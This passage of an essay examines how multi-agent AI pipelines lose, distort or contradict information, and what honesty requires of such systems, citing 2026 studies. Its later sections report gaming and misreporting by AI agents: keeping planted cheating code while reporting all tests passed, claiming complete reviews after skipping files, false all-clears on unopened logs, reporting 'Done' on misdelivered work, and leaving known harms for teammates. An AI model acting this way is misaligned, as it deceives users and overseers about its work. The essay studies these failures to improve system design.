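- Common knowledge: both know that the plan will fail, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

With D, S, E and C for these four kinds, the relation between them for any claim φ is

Cφ ⇒ Eφ ⇒ Sφ ⇒ Dφ ⇒ φ

The last step holds because nobody can know something false. But components can have false beliefs, and pooling those might produce a contradiction instead of an answer.

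A puzzle about two children shows why the top of this scale matters. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and then keeps asking whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice can now reason that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so hers must be muddy. If the father had made no announcement, or had told each child privately, she could never work this out, because she wouldn't know that Bob knew that anyone was muddy.

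Agents can fail even when they have the facts, because they don't know what the others know. An agent that assumes everyone else has the same information has no reason to mention its own.

Logicians disagree about what "pooling" involves. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) compares 12 definitions. Under one common approach, distributed knowledge includes whatever the group could establish by ruling out possibilities if its members merged their information by any means, even by merging their databases or neural networks. Under another, it includes only what follows from statements that members could make to one another. Everything that counts under the second approach also counts under the first, but the reverse isn't always true. The second is more realistic for components that exchange text, since a model may contain information that it can't put into words.

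Both approaches treat a group as knowing everything that follows logically from what its members know, however remote the consequence. This makes distributed knowledge a poor standard for assigning blame. The permissive version of the collective knowledge doctrine had the same problem. Distributed knowledge is still useful as an upper limit on what a group could work out, and experiments can measure how far short of that limit groups fall.

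### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have measured this in people since the 1980s with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts every group member has favour a wrong answer and the facts that reveal the right one are spread among the members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a test that applies this method to language models.

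In one task, four leaders of a village must decide where to evacuate. They have these facts:

| Who has it | Fact |
|---|---|
| All four | West City has hotels with supplies, and the way there is over a bridge |
| All four | East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and the way there is through a tunnel |
| All four | North Hill has a usable school without much privacy, and the ways there are a driveway and walking trails |
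| All four | A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

The driveway to North Hill is the only way out, because the dam will flood the bridge and the fire has closed the tunnel. But the facts every agent has make North Hill look worst. To rule out the bridge, the group needs the facts from agents 1 and 2, and to rule out the tunnel it needs those from agents 3 and 4. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

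Li and colleagues wrote three tasks by hand and adapted five from earlier studies of people. For the rest, they had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidates and attempt each one without any discussion, both with all the facts and with the facts divided among agents. They kept a task only if agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with divided facts. This left 57 of the candidates, for a total of 65 tasks.

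The researchers then tested 15 models from four families. They also gave the three handwritten tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who had 15 minutes to chat and earned money for correct answers.

| Group | Tasks | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
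| 15 models | 65 | 8.2% to 21.7% | 30.1% on average | 80.7% on average |

Discussion helped both people and models, but both still did much worse than individuals who had all the facts. Task difficulty can't explain the gap, because only the distribution of the facts differs between the two conditions. A model that picks North Hill when it has all eight facts can draw the necessary conclusions, so when four copies of it pick West City, something must have gone wrong in the discussion.

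This argument is weaker for some models than for others. GPT-4.1 filtered the generated tasks, so they are ones it can solve, but the weakest model tested was right only 43.5% of the time when given all the facts. The argument holds up well for the strongest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.1% with all the facts and 67.1% after discussion, the best result of any group. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than with all the facts.

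Larger groups tended to do worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, groups of six gained more than groups of five, and the results for groups of five or more come from only five tasks per group size.

### Asking, passing on and using

A fact that one component has can fail to affect the answer for different reasons, which three of the earlier variants of the refund assistant illustrate:

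- Failing to ask: no component requests the fact in a way that brings it out. In the lost-page variant, the retriever's search doesn't return the policy page.
- Failing to pass on: a component has the fact and leaves it out. In the cut-condition variant, the summariser receives the rule and drops "before you travel".
- Failing to use: the fact arrives but doesn't change the answer. In the contradicted-page variant, the answerer reads the rule and says yes anyway.

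Li and colleagues separated failures to share information from failures to use it by making every agent put all its information into its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the failure was in asking for facts and passing them on. Adding a "secretary" that summarised the discussion after every round raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 24.1%, because the summaries could include only what the agents had already shared.

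Instructions helped only partly. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 36.7% when its agents were told that their information differed, and to 46.7% when they were told to share everything. The experiment may exaggerate the problem a little, because the standard prompt instructed agents to keep each message to one or two sentences.

All these models are now old. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 newer ones on eight aspects of teamwork, including sharing and seeking information. In those tests, a scripted teammate has the decisive fact but doesn't see its importance, so the model has to keep asking until the teammate shares it. Wu and colleagues counted only tasks that the model could solve alone when given all the facts.

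The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests on average, while models with downloadable weights passed 30%. The tests are easier than HiddenBench in one way, since one capable model that asks good questions can be enough for the team to succeed. Still, failing to ask seems much rarer in the best current models, though it remains common in the cheaper ones, which a developer might well choose for the minor components of a pipeline.

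Strong models have more trouble using what they find. In another set of tests, Wu and colleagues gave each model a session in which a weaker model had already cheated, for example by adding a line of code that returned a wrong value to pass a faulty test. The flagship models passed 81% of these handovers, compared with 97% when they did the same tasks from the start. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed one such line, called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed.

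Better information at the handoff had mixed effects. When the new model received a list of its predecessor's changes, tampered test files survived in 1 of 18 runs instead of 17. But special-case code of the kind Opus kept still survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22.

### Choosing who speaks next

If agents fail mainly at asking for information, a separate program could decide what to ask and whom. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, built a controller that does this without seeing the agents' private facts or answering the question itself.

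Before each message, every agent states how probable it thinks each answer is. The controller uses these probabilities and the conversation so far to calculate a score, J, for the state of the discussion:

J = w₁H + w₂D + w₃R − w₄G + w₅C + w₆P

Here H is the group's uncertainty, D is the disagreement among its members, R is how much the last message repeated earlier ones, G is how much new evidence it added, C is the length of the conversation, and P is a penalty for early confidence based on weak evidence. The weights w₁ to w₆ are fixed in advance, and a lower J is better.

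The controller then proposes one of four moves. It can challenge the leading answer, ask an agent to clarify a disagreement, ask for new evidence, or bring in an agent that has said little. For a challenge or a clarification, the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's average speaks next. For the other two moves, the agent that has spoken least speaks next.

Before carrying out the proposal, Consilience tries every available move on a copy of the discussion and compares the resulting scores. The "regret" of a move is its J minus the lowest J of any move. For example, if asking for clarification leads to a J of 0.60 and asking for evidence leads to 0.45, clarification has a regret of at least 0.15. If the proposed move's regret is above a threshold, Consilience makes the move with the lowest regret instead.

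The threshold comes from *n* earlier discussions. Babu and colleagues sort the regrets of the controller's proposals at the same stage of those discussions and take the *k*th smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 19 discussions and α set to 0.1, *k* is 18. The proposal's regret in a new discussion of the same kind will then be within the threshold at least 90% of the time. This guarantee applies to J, which the researchers designed by hand, and doesn't ensure that the discussion reaches the right answer.

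The best version of the controller, which used fixed rules to choose its moves, averaged 83% accuracy across 12 models on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when agents took turns. It beat versions in which a language model or a small neural network chose the moves. Agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them averaged about 70%. For 11 of the 12 models, at least one of the four versions matched or beat this figure.

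Agents that each have only some of the facts could do better than agents that have all of them, because a model can overlook a fact in a long list. Agents in a discussion consider the facts a few at a time and revise their answers. A fairer comparison would also give the fully informed agents several rounds to think.

Removing the move that brings in quiet agents reduced accuracy the most, which supports the view that the facts were available but nobody was drawing them out. Trying every move before each message takes a lot of computation, but simpler methods can achieve much of the benefit. Li and colleagues had agents talk for two rounds, in which each shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading answer might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. On their 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80.0%.

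### Summaries that lose the source and the doubt

A fact can also reach the next component without the details needed to judge it. Suppose the airline adds an agent that researches difficult questions, and its notes pass through two more components before they reach the answerer:

| Component | Text passed on |
|---|---|
| Research agent | "One passenger on a travel forum says the airline paid a late claim. I found no confirmation." |
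| Summariser | "The airline has paid a late claim." |
| Planner | "The airline pays late claims." |

The summariser leaves out that the claim came from a stranger on a forum and that the agent found no confirmation of it. The planner then restates one alleged payment as a general practice. Each sentence looks like a reasonable shortening of the one before, but the answerer ends up with a false rule and no sign that anyone questioned it.

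The answerer can't fix this by reasoning more carefully, because a confirmed report from the finance department could have produced the same summary. Someone would have to go back to the original note to learn that the claim was a rumour.

The risk also grows with the number of handoffs. If each handoff independently has a 90% chance of preserving the words "I found no confirmation", the words survive five handoffs only 59% of the time.

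Similar losses occur in real systems. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) cites research on assistants that compress conversations before storing them. The compression kept users' misconceptions but discarded the context that clarified them, which made the assistants more likely to agree with the user's mistakes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that its model Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A user who reads such a claim would naturally assume that the model giving the answer had checked it.

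### Guesses about the user

Assistants with memory can lose the same distinction between what someone told them and their own guesses. Sun and colleagues gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, for example that a person is a software engineer, went rock climbing and has a cat. They then compared the models' claims about these people in three situations.

When the models were asked directly to list everything they could infer from the facts, a separate model acting as judge marked only 0.7% to 4.6% of their inferences as incorrect.

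The models were much less careful when given a writing task. Sun and colleagues asked for six pieces of personalised writing, including a dating profile, a letter of recommendation and a description of the person's home. The judge sorted 143,616 claims from these texts into those that restated a fact, those that followed from a fact by common sense, those that relied on a stereotype and those with no basis. On average, 41.6% of a model's claims relied on a stereotype or had no basis, and the share was at least 35% for every model. A human annotator who checked 400 of the claims agreed with the judge on 89.8% of them.

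Sun and colleagues studied what models store by having each one update a written profile of the user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their inferences from one round to the next. In one case, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for the first time.

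Sun and colleagues call the gap between these situations a form of "behavioral dishonesty", since the models seem able to recognise a guess when asked but don't treat it as one elsewhere. The term seems too strong for the writing tasks. Anyone who asks an assistant to describe a home it knows nothing about is inviting it to invent things, and the share of unsupported claims depended heavily on the request, at 57.8% for the home and 27.0% for a birthday present.

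The stored profiles are more worrying, because a component that reads "urban professional lifestyle" a month later can't tell that the description began as a guess. But this part of the study used only two invented people, and the instructions told models to retain earlier attributes. The writing tasks also didn't draw on the stored profiles, so the study doesn't trace any guess from memory to a later answer.

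Asking models to report their own guesses is an unreliable way to choose between them. Qwen3-8B classified only 13.0% of its own claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, while the judge put the figure at 48.7%, the highest. Models that reported fewer guesses tended to make more of them, though with only 12 models this could be chance. Self-checks were more useful for finding which of a single model's texts contained the most guesses.

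### Reports of work that nobody did

An agent's final report is also a handoff, and often the only one the user reads. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to test whether such reports describe the work accurately. In each of its five tasks, the agent must review a set of files, for example to check a payment service before release or vet a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set fits within every model's input limit and contains defects that the researchers planted.

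The measure of reading was lenient. A file counted as read if even one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's input. Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models up to 20 times on each task, and sorted the 1,140 runs by what the agent did and what it reported:

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
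| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading because they either contained a false claim or omitted the fact that files were skipped. Agents that admitted to skipping files missed even more defects than the others, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

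Here the missing information was in the agent's own record of its actions, so it didn't need to ask anyone. It either failed to use the record when writing the report or failed to report what it found there. The test doesn't show which. By the speaker standard, an agent was dishonest only if it judged its review incomplete and said otherwise. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, but they didn't test this. They designed the tasks to be demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates shouldn't be taken as typical of all agent work.

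Using helper agents increased the share of reviews that covered every file, but it clearly didn't make the reports on unfinished work more honest. Smyth and colleagues tested this in a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, in which they either required or prohibited helpers. When a review with helpers was still incomplete, between 83% and 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher than without helpers. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the reviews that remain incomplete with helpers may be the harder ones.

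Agents also overstate their work in ways that counting files wouldn't reveal. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) attributes 235 unfaithful claims, or 69.3% of its total, to agents overstating what their work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place and hadn't checked whether it had arrived, so the person who requested the changes didn't have them.

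### Teams in which nobody checks

Some models are more likely to make claims about logs they haven't opened when they have more agents to review. Wu and colleagues asked models to review the work of up to 16 teammates, one of whom had deleted log entries that revealed a forbidden change. They counted a "false all-clear" when the model opened only some of the logs, didn't report the deletion and still made a claim about every log. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never did this with 4 teammates or fewer, but did it in 21% of runs with 8 and 74% of runs with 16. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol avoided the error by opening all 16 logs every time.

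Agents may also leave a problem for another agent to handle. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility in people. Bystanders, for example, are slower to help because others could. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in Claude models by comparing a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

In their main task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance the two goals. Programs built by teams caught fewer cases than those built by single agents. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus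 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Another model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Each programmer usually worked on one part. Some who saw the harm said that another agent should fix it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or said nothing.

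To find out how much of the difference these behaviours explained, Srinivasan and colleagues estimated each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team, then estimated it again with testing, noticing and fixing held constant. If the advantage shrinks, those behaviours account for part of it.

| Arrangement | Extra cases caught (points) | With the three behaviours held constant | Share explained |
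|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The safety lead was a programmer whom the manager made responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change anyone's code. In the safety document, the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The document hardly affected testing or noticing, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it worked by making each programmer more cautious.

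These figures are good evidence that diffusion of responsibility contributed to the gap, but the researchers only observed the three behaviours and didn't assign them, so the shares in the last column might not be causal. A second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles, gave weaker support. Teams again did worse on safety, by 3 to 17 points depending on the model, but the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant. Agents in these teams rarely noticed any harm.

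Designers often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work unasked can cause damage too. This becomes a problem when no agent is responsible for the system as a whole. Having the programmers review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions mentioned the safety of the whole system. Combining a safety lead with a safety document was the most reliable remedy on both tasks, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. In the refund assistant, no component is responsible for checking whether the reply answers the user's question, so each could do its own job well without any of them detecting that the passenger is about to fly too soon.

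## Whether an honest system must be coherent

When nobody checks a system's components against one another, they can tell the same passenger opposite things. Suppose the airline adds a component to the refund assistant that prints the relevant rule under each reply. The reply reads "You can apply for the bereavement fare after your trip", and the text below it reads "We do not accept applications after travel." One of these statements must be false. There is also an argument that the assistant is dishonest, whichever one it is:

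1. The assistant addresses the passenger as one speaker.
2. A speaker that asserts both a claim and its negation asserts something it doesn't believe.
3. A speaker that asserts something it doesn't believe is not honest.
4. An assistant that contradicts itself is therefore not honest.

Step 3 follows from the definition of honesty, but steps 1 and 2 can be disputed. The argument also covers only what the assistant asserts, not disagreements among its components that never reach the user.

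### One speaker or several

A newspaper that prints two opposing letters doesn't contradict itself, because each letter has its own author. This also applies to some AI products. On Google's results pages, the Featured Snippet often quotes someone else's website, so when it conflicts with the AI Overview, two different authors may be disagreeing. The airline could try the same defence by labelling its two texts "AI answer" and "Fare rules".

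The best reply is that a labelled text comes from a separate speaker only if someone else is responsible for it. Here the airline is responsible for both texts, as Air Canada was in Moffatt's case.

The number of speakers may also depend on who is reading. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe three friends who go climbing together. Bella is always 15 minutes late, so Moritz says they will meet at 16:15 when he means 16:30. Kin has discussed the problem with Moritz and knows he means 16:30, but Bella doesn't, so the same words are honest towards Kin and dishonest towards Bella. Similarly, an engineer who knows the refund assistant's design could read its page as the output of two components, while a passenger would reasonably read it as one airline's advice.

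### Many claims and an admission of error

People can honestly assert things that can't all be true. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) considers an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that this one contains some, and says so in the preface. Makinson quotes a real example from a mathematics textbook, whose author thanks colleagues and adds that "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein are not their fault". If every statement in the body of such a book is true, the preface is false. Yet the author seems sincere and sensible. An airline is in the same position if it publishes hundreds of fare rules with a note that some contain mistakes.

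Makinson tentatively proposed that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He noted the "perhaps unwelcome implication" that the author must change some beliefs to have a rational set. By 2012, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, he accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and proposed criteria for when to keep them.

Clarke's *Preface Writers Are Consistent* describes a game, devised by the philosopher Richard Foley, that shows why keeping inconsistent beliefs can make sense. Nine of ten cups hide a pea, and you guess whether each cup has one, winning $1 for each correct guess and losing $1 for each wrong one. If you guess "pea" every time, you are certain to make one mistake, but you win $8. If you pick one cup at random as the empty one, you win $10 if right and $6 if wrong, for an average of $6.40.

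Clarke denies that authors like Makinson's are inconsistent. He imagines a questioner telling a historian, Jennifer, that by making so many claims she has in effect made the arrogant claim that she is free of error. Jennifer can reasonably answer that she never said that. In Clarke's view, the context changes between the preface and the body of the book, so the beliefs they express don't conflict. On either view, the author asserts only what the author believes, so we can judge the author's honesty without settling this dispute.

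The preface still doesn't excuse the refund assistant. If *n* claims can't all be true, at least one is false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. They therefore can't all have a probability of being true above

1 − 1/*n*

This limit is about 99% for a book of 100 statements and a preface, so the author can be confident of every one. It is 90% for the ten guesses about the cups. For a claim and its negation, it is only 50%, so a speaker with coherent probabilities can't think it more likely than not that the airline accepts late claims and also more likely than not that it doesn't.

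### Beliefs in separate fragments

A speaker with less orderly beliefs might hold both claims anyway. In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis recalls believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explains that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all at once.

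Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how Lewis would behave with these beliefs. If asked which way was north, he would point across the street when on Nassau Street, but along the tracks when on the train. To get from one to the other, he would walk at right angles to both. No single mental map could explain all of this behaviour.

Lewis could therefore have given contradictory directions on different days and believed what he said each time. This is a good objection to step 2, because a pipeline is fragmented almost by design. Its components work from different text, so the refund assistant can give one passenger the correct deadline and tell another that there is no deadline, and the answerer can be sincere both times.

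Lewis's own account suggests a reply, since he says he never believed the three claims as one combined claim because no fragment of his beliefs contained all of them. A speaker who makes two statements in one reply normally invites the listener to accept them together. If so, the assistant's page asserts a combined claim that no component believes, and step 2 holds for that page, though not for answers given to different passengers on different days.

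This reply assumes that a fragmented believer believes whatever is in any one fragment. Lewis allows that we could instead count as beliefs only what is in every fragment. The assistant would then have no belief about late claims, and neither statement would be honest, even by itself. This stricter standard seems wrong for a person like Lewis, who sincerely believed each claim. But the looser standard is too permissive for a large system, which could honestly assert almost anything if enough of its components disagreed.

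Honesty therefore requires only a limited form of coherence. An honest system can have conflicting beliefs and give different users inconsistent answers, but it can't, as one speaker, assert a flat contradiction in a single reply.

### Agreement that hides a conflict

Coherence doesn't guarantee honesty either. The airline could remove the contradiction by switching off the component that prints the rule. The remaining statements would agree with each other, but the passenger would lose the only correct statement.

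Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss a similar case involving a person. Cooper, a detective, wants to learn the secrets of a flat-earth society that tests new members with a lie detector. He takes a pill that makes him believe for the evening that the earth is flat, says so, and passes the test. His statement is honest by itself, but it is part of a dishonest plan. An airline that switched off the accurate component to sell more tickets would be doing much the same thing.

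Models can also hide a conflict without anyone planning it. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller. The models mentioned the conflict in 96% of responses when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but in only half when they performed ordinary tasks in those roles. On these tasks, they followed just one role in 45% of responses, and 35% of the apparent compromises still favoured one side. The conflicts were between instructions, so the models weren't necessarily asserting anything false, but a user who saw only the answer would often have had no sign that it favoured one side.

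### Whether a compromise is anyone's belief

A repair can also produce a view that no component holds. In the election example, Kotawala's projection replaces the 0.6 for each party with 0.5, though neither component thinks that the race is even. Whether the system can honestly say "The Republican has a 50% chance" depends on where its beliefs lie:

- If the system believes what most of its components believe, or what the components with authority believe, it has no belief in 50% and can't honestly state it as its view.
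- If its belief is a position that the people in charge have adopted, 50% qualifies as long as they chose the repaired forecast as the official figure. By de Ridder's account, they must also believe that the repair is reliable, which they couldn't if they knew that a third candidate had a real chance.
- If its belief is whatever best explains its behaviour, 50% qualifies only if the rest of the system uses that figure. A system that states 50% but names the Republican when someone asks for the favourite doesn't believe the race is even.

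By the speaker standard, the statement is honest if the model that writes it receives just the repaired figure and accepts it.

A compromise can become a real belief. Lewis eventually concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. This new belief, which none of his fragments had contained, replaced the old ones. A projection that changes only the displayed number, however, leaves the components' estimates unchanged.

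The system can avoid the problem by describing what it did. On all of these accounts, it would be honest to say "Our two estimates conflicted, and the adjusted figure is 50%", but "Our forecasters think the race is even" would misdescribe the components.

### What to tell the passenger

The airline has three basic options when the assistant's components disagree about late claims:

| Policy | Reply |
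|---|---|
| Reconcile silently | "No. You must apply before you travel." |
| Report the disagreement | "Our fare rules require you to apply before you travel. Our refund form asks for your ticket, which may mean that you can apply later." |
| Decline to answer | "Our information about this conflicts, so I can't answer. Please call us." |

Silent reconciliation gives the passenger one clear instruction, but if the assistant picks the wrong source, the passenger gets a confident "yes" and no warning. Silent reconciliation is defensible when there is a good reason to prefer one source. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) recommends relying on recent sources when a fact has changed over time, such as how many people have been on the International Space Station. For a question like whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, it recommends presenting the different views neutrally. The airline's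 rules are better evidence of its policy than a form that merely asks for a ticket, so the assistant can honestly answer "no" without mentioning the form. If two versions of the rules conflicted and nobody knew which was in force, the assistant would have no good reason to prefer either one.

What a speaker should assert also depends on the stakes for the listener. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues imagine Norma, who believes from a weather report that it won't rain. She can tell Bob this if he is deciding whether to take an umbrella, but she shouldn't say it without qualification if he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain. Their rule is that a speaker shouldn't assert something if the speaker has reason to think the listener wouldn't rely on it, given the stakes and the speaker's evidence. A passenger about to pay full fare in the hope of a refund is more like Bob planning the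 hike.

Reporting the disagreement gives the passenger that warning, but leaves the passenger to decide which source is right. Experiments suggest that people don't always use such warnings well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices with an AI that combined a judgment based on photos with one based on specifications. Showing participants that the two judgments disagreed had almost no effect on their decisions. Showing that they agreed made participants accept correct advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). The AI was designed to be equally accurate whether or not the judgments agreed, so participants were right not to treat disagreement as a warning, but they should not have treated agreement as confirmation.

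*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports a larger effect of disagreement. In one task, people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, saw predictions from three AIs, and could then change their answer. People who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, but 60% of the time when two were wrong and one was right. Disagreement also made people who started with the wrong answer less likely to correct it. They switched 90% of the time when all three AIs were right, but 46% of the time when only two were. With five AIs, people's accuracy improved after a four-to-one split but not significantly after a three-to-two split. The researchers didn't assign the splits, so the cases that divided the AIs may also have been harder.

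Other studies also suggest that inconsistency can either help or hinder appropriate reliance on AI. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams assisted by two AI agents were more likely to underuse their help when the agents disagreed.

A better version of disclosure tells the user what to do about the conflict. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that answers from the most credible source and adds notes on the conflict, the sources and its confidence. The refund assistant could say, "Apply before you travel, because our fare rules require it. Please don't rely on our refund form if it suggests otherwise." This advice is safe even if the airline accepts late claims, because a passenger who applies before travelling qualifies under either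 rule. The passenger gets one usable answer, though it takes longer to read and applying first might delay the trip.

Declining to answer is therefore hard to defend here, because it would leave a bereaved passenger, who may need to fly that day, to guess or wait on the phone. Declining makes more sense when a wrong answer would do serious harm, no course of action is safe under both views, and a person who can settle the question is available soon.

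A refusal must also give its real reason. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) gives a system credit for recognising a conflict between documents only if it describes what they disagree about, so replying only that it has "insufficient information" fails. If the refund assistant said "I have no information about this", that would also be false, because it has two texts on the subject. If it mentioned both, the passenger could ask the airline's staff about them.

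## Shared belief records and checks across parts

Some part of the refund assistant must detect a conflict between its sources before the assistant can tell a passenger about it. In the original pipeline, no part checks for conflicts, and the rewriter, answerer and suggester all work from different text. One remedy is a single explicit record of what the system takes to be true, which every component reads before acting and updates when it gets new information. The rewriter would store "this user plans to apply after the trip", the answerer would store the rule from the policy page, and software could compare the two entries.

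Such a record would also make it easier to say what the system believes, but only if the record determines the replies. An airline could keep a fully accurate record that its answerer doesn't use. An evaluator can check whether the answerer uses the record, as with the policy page, by changing an entry and seeing whether the replies change.

### Recorded reasons and shared blackboards

Programs kept track of their own beliefs long before language models existed. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system (TMS), which stores the reasons for each belief and uses them to work out what to believe now. According to Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption Based TMS*, such a system saves every inference so that a problem-solving program never has to repeat one, allows default conclusions to stand until evidence against them arrives, and keeps the database free of contradictions.

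Storing the reasons for a belief lets a system drop the belief when those reasons no longer hold. Suppose the refund assistant infers from the refund form that late claims are possible, and then infers that a passenger can safely fly before claiming. If the airline withdraws the form, a truth maintenance system drops both conclusions unless something else supports them. A store that holds only the conclusions would keep them, much as the agents in Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment kept a belief after its promoters had gone.

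In a blackboard system, expert modules communicate through a shared data structure rather than directly. Each module reads the structure and adds hypotheses or partial solutions to it, and a control unit decides which module acts next. *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (Nii, 1986) identifies the first such system as Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that evolved between 1971 and 1976.

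Han and Zhang (2025) rebuilt this design with language models in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*. Their agents have no memories of their own and communicate only through the blackboard. One agent, the conflict-resolver, looks for contradictory messages and names the agents that wrote them. Those agents discuss the conflict in a private space, then each posts a new message.

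Across six benchmarks, the system answered 81.7% of questions correctly on average, compared with 80.6% for the best alternative in the same comparison. These scores don't measure whether the conflict-resolver found the contradictions or left the blackboard consistent. On one set of mathematics problems, all the agents agreed on an answer only 29.4% of the time, so agents can read the same record and still disagree.

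A simpler design settles conflicts automatically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample code for a blackboard that keeps whichever entry has the higher confidence. If the suggester stored "late claims are accepted" with a confidence of 0.95 and the answerer stored the correct rule with 0.90, the blackboard would keep the false entry.

### Finding the least costly set of beliefs

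BeliefBank, the 2021 system that stores each belief with a label and a strength, considers all the related entries together. Kassner and colleagues linked the beliefs with rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and gave each rule a weight. A program called a solver then chooses the true-or-false labels with the lowest total cost:

cost = strengths of the beliefs it reverses + weights of the rules it breaks

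Computer scientists call this a weighted MaxSAT problem. BeliefBank also multiplies the model's confidences by a scaling factor, which the following example leaves out.

Suppose the refund assistant's record contains two conflicting entries, with strengths invented for this example. "Passengers must apply before they travel" comes from the policy page and has a strength of 0.9. "Passengers can apply after they travel" comes from the suggester's question and has a strength of 0.6. Under a rule with a weight of 1.0, the second must be false if the first is true. Keeping both entries breaks the rule and adds a penalty of 1.0, while rejecting the first adds 0.9 and rejecting the second adds 0.6. The solver chooses the smallest penalty, so it correctly rejects the second entry.

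Now add two more entries, each with a rule that links it to late claims:

- "The refund form asks for a ticket" has a strength of 0.9. The rule that this makes late claims possible has a weight of 0.3.
- "The airline has paid a late claim" has a strength of 0.8. A summariser took it from an unconfirmed forum post. The rule that this makes late claims possible has a weight of 0.4.

Rejecting late claims now breaks both of the new rules, which adds 0.7 to the cost.

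| Choice | Cost with two entries | Cost with four entries |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both the policy and late claims | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reject late claims | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Reject the policy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reject both | 1.5 | 2.2 |

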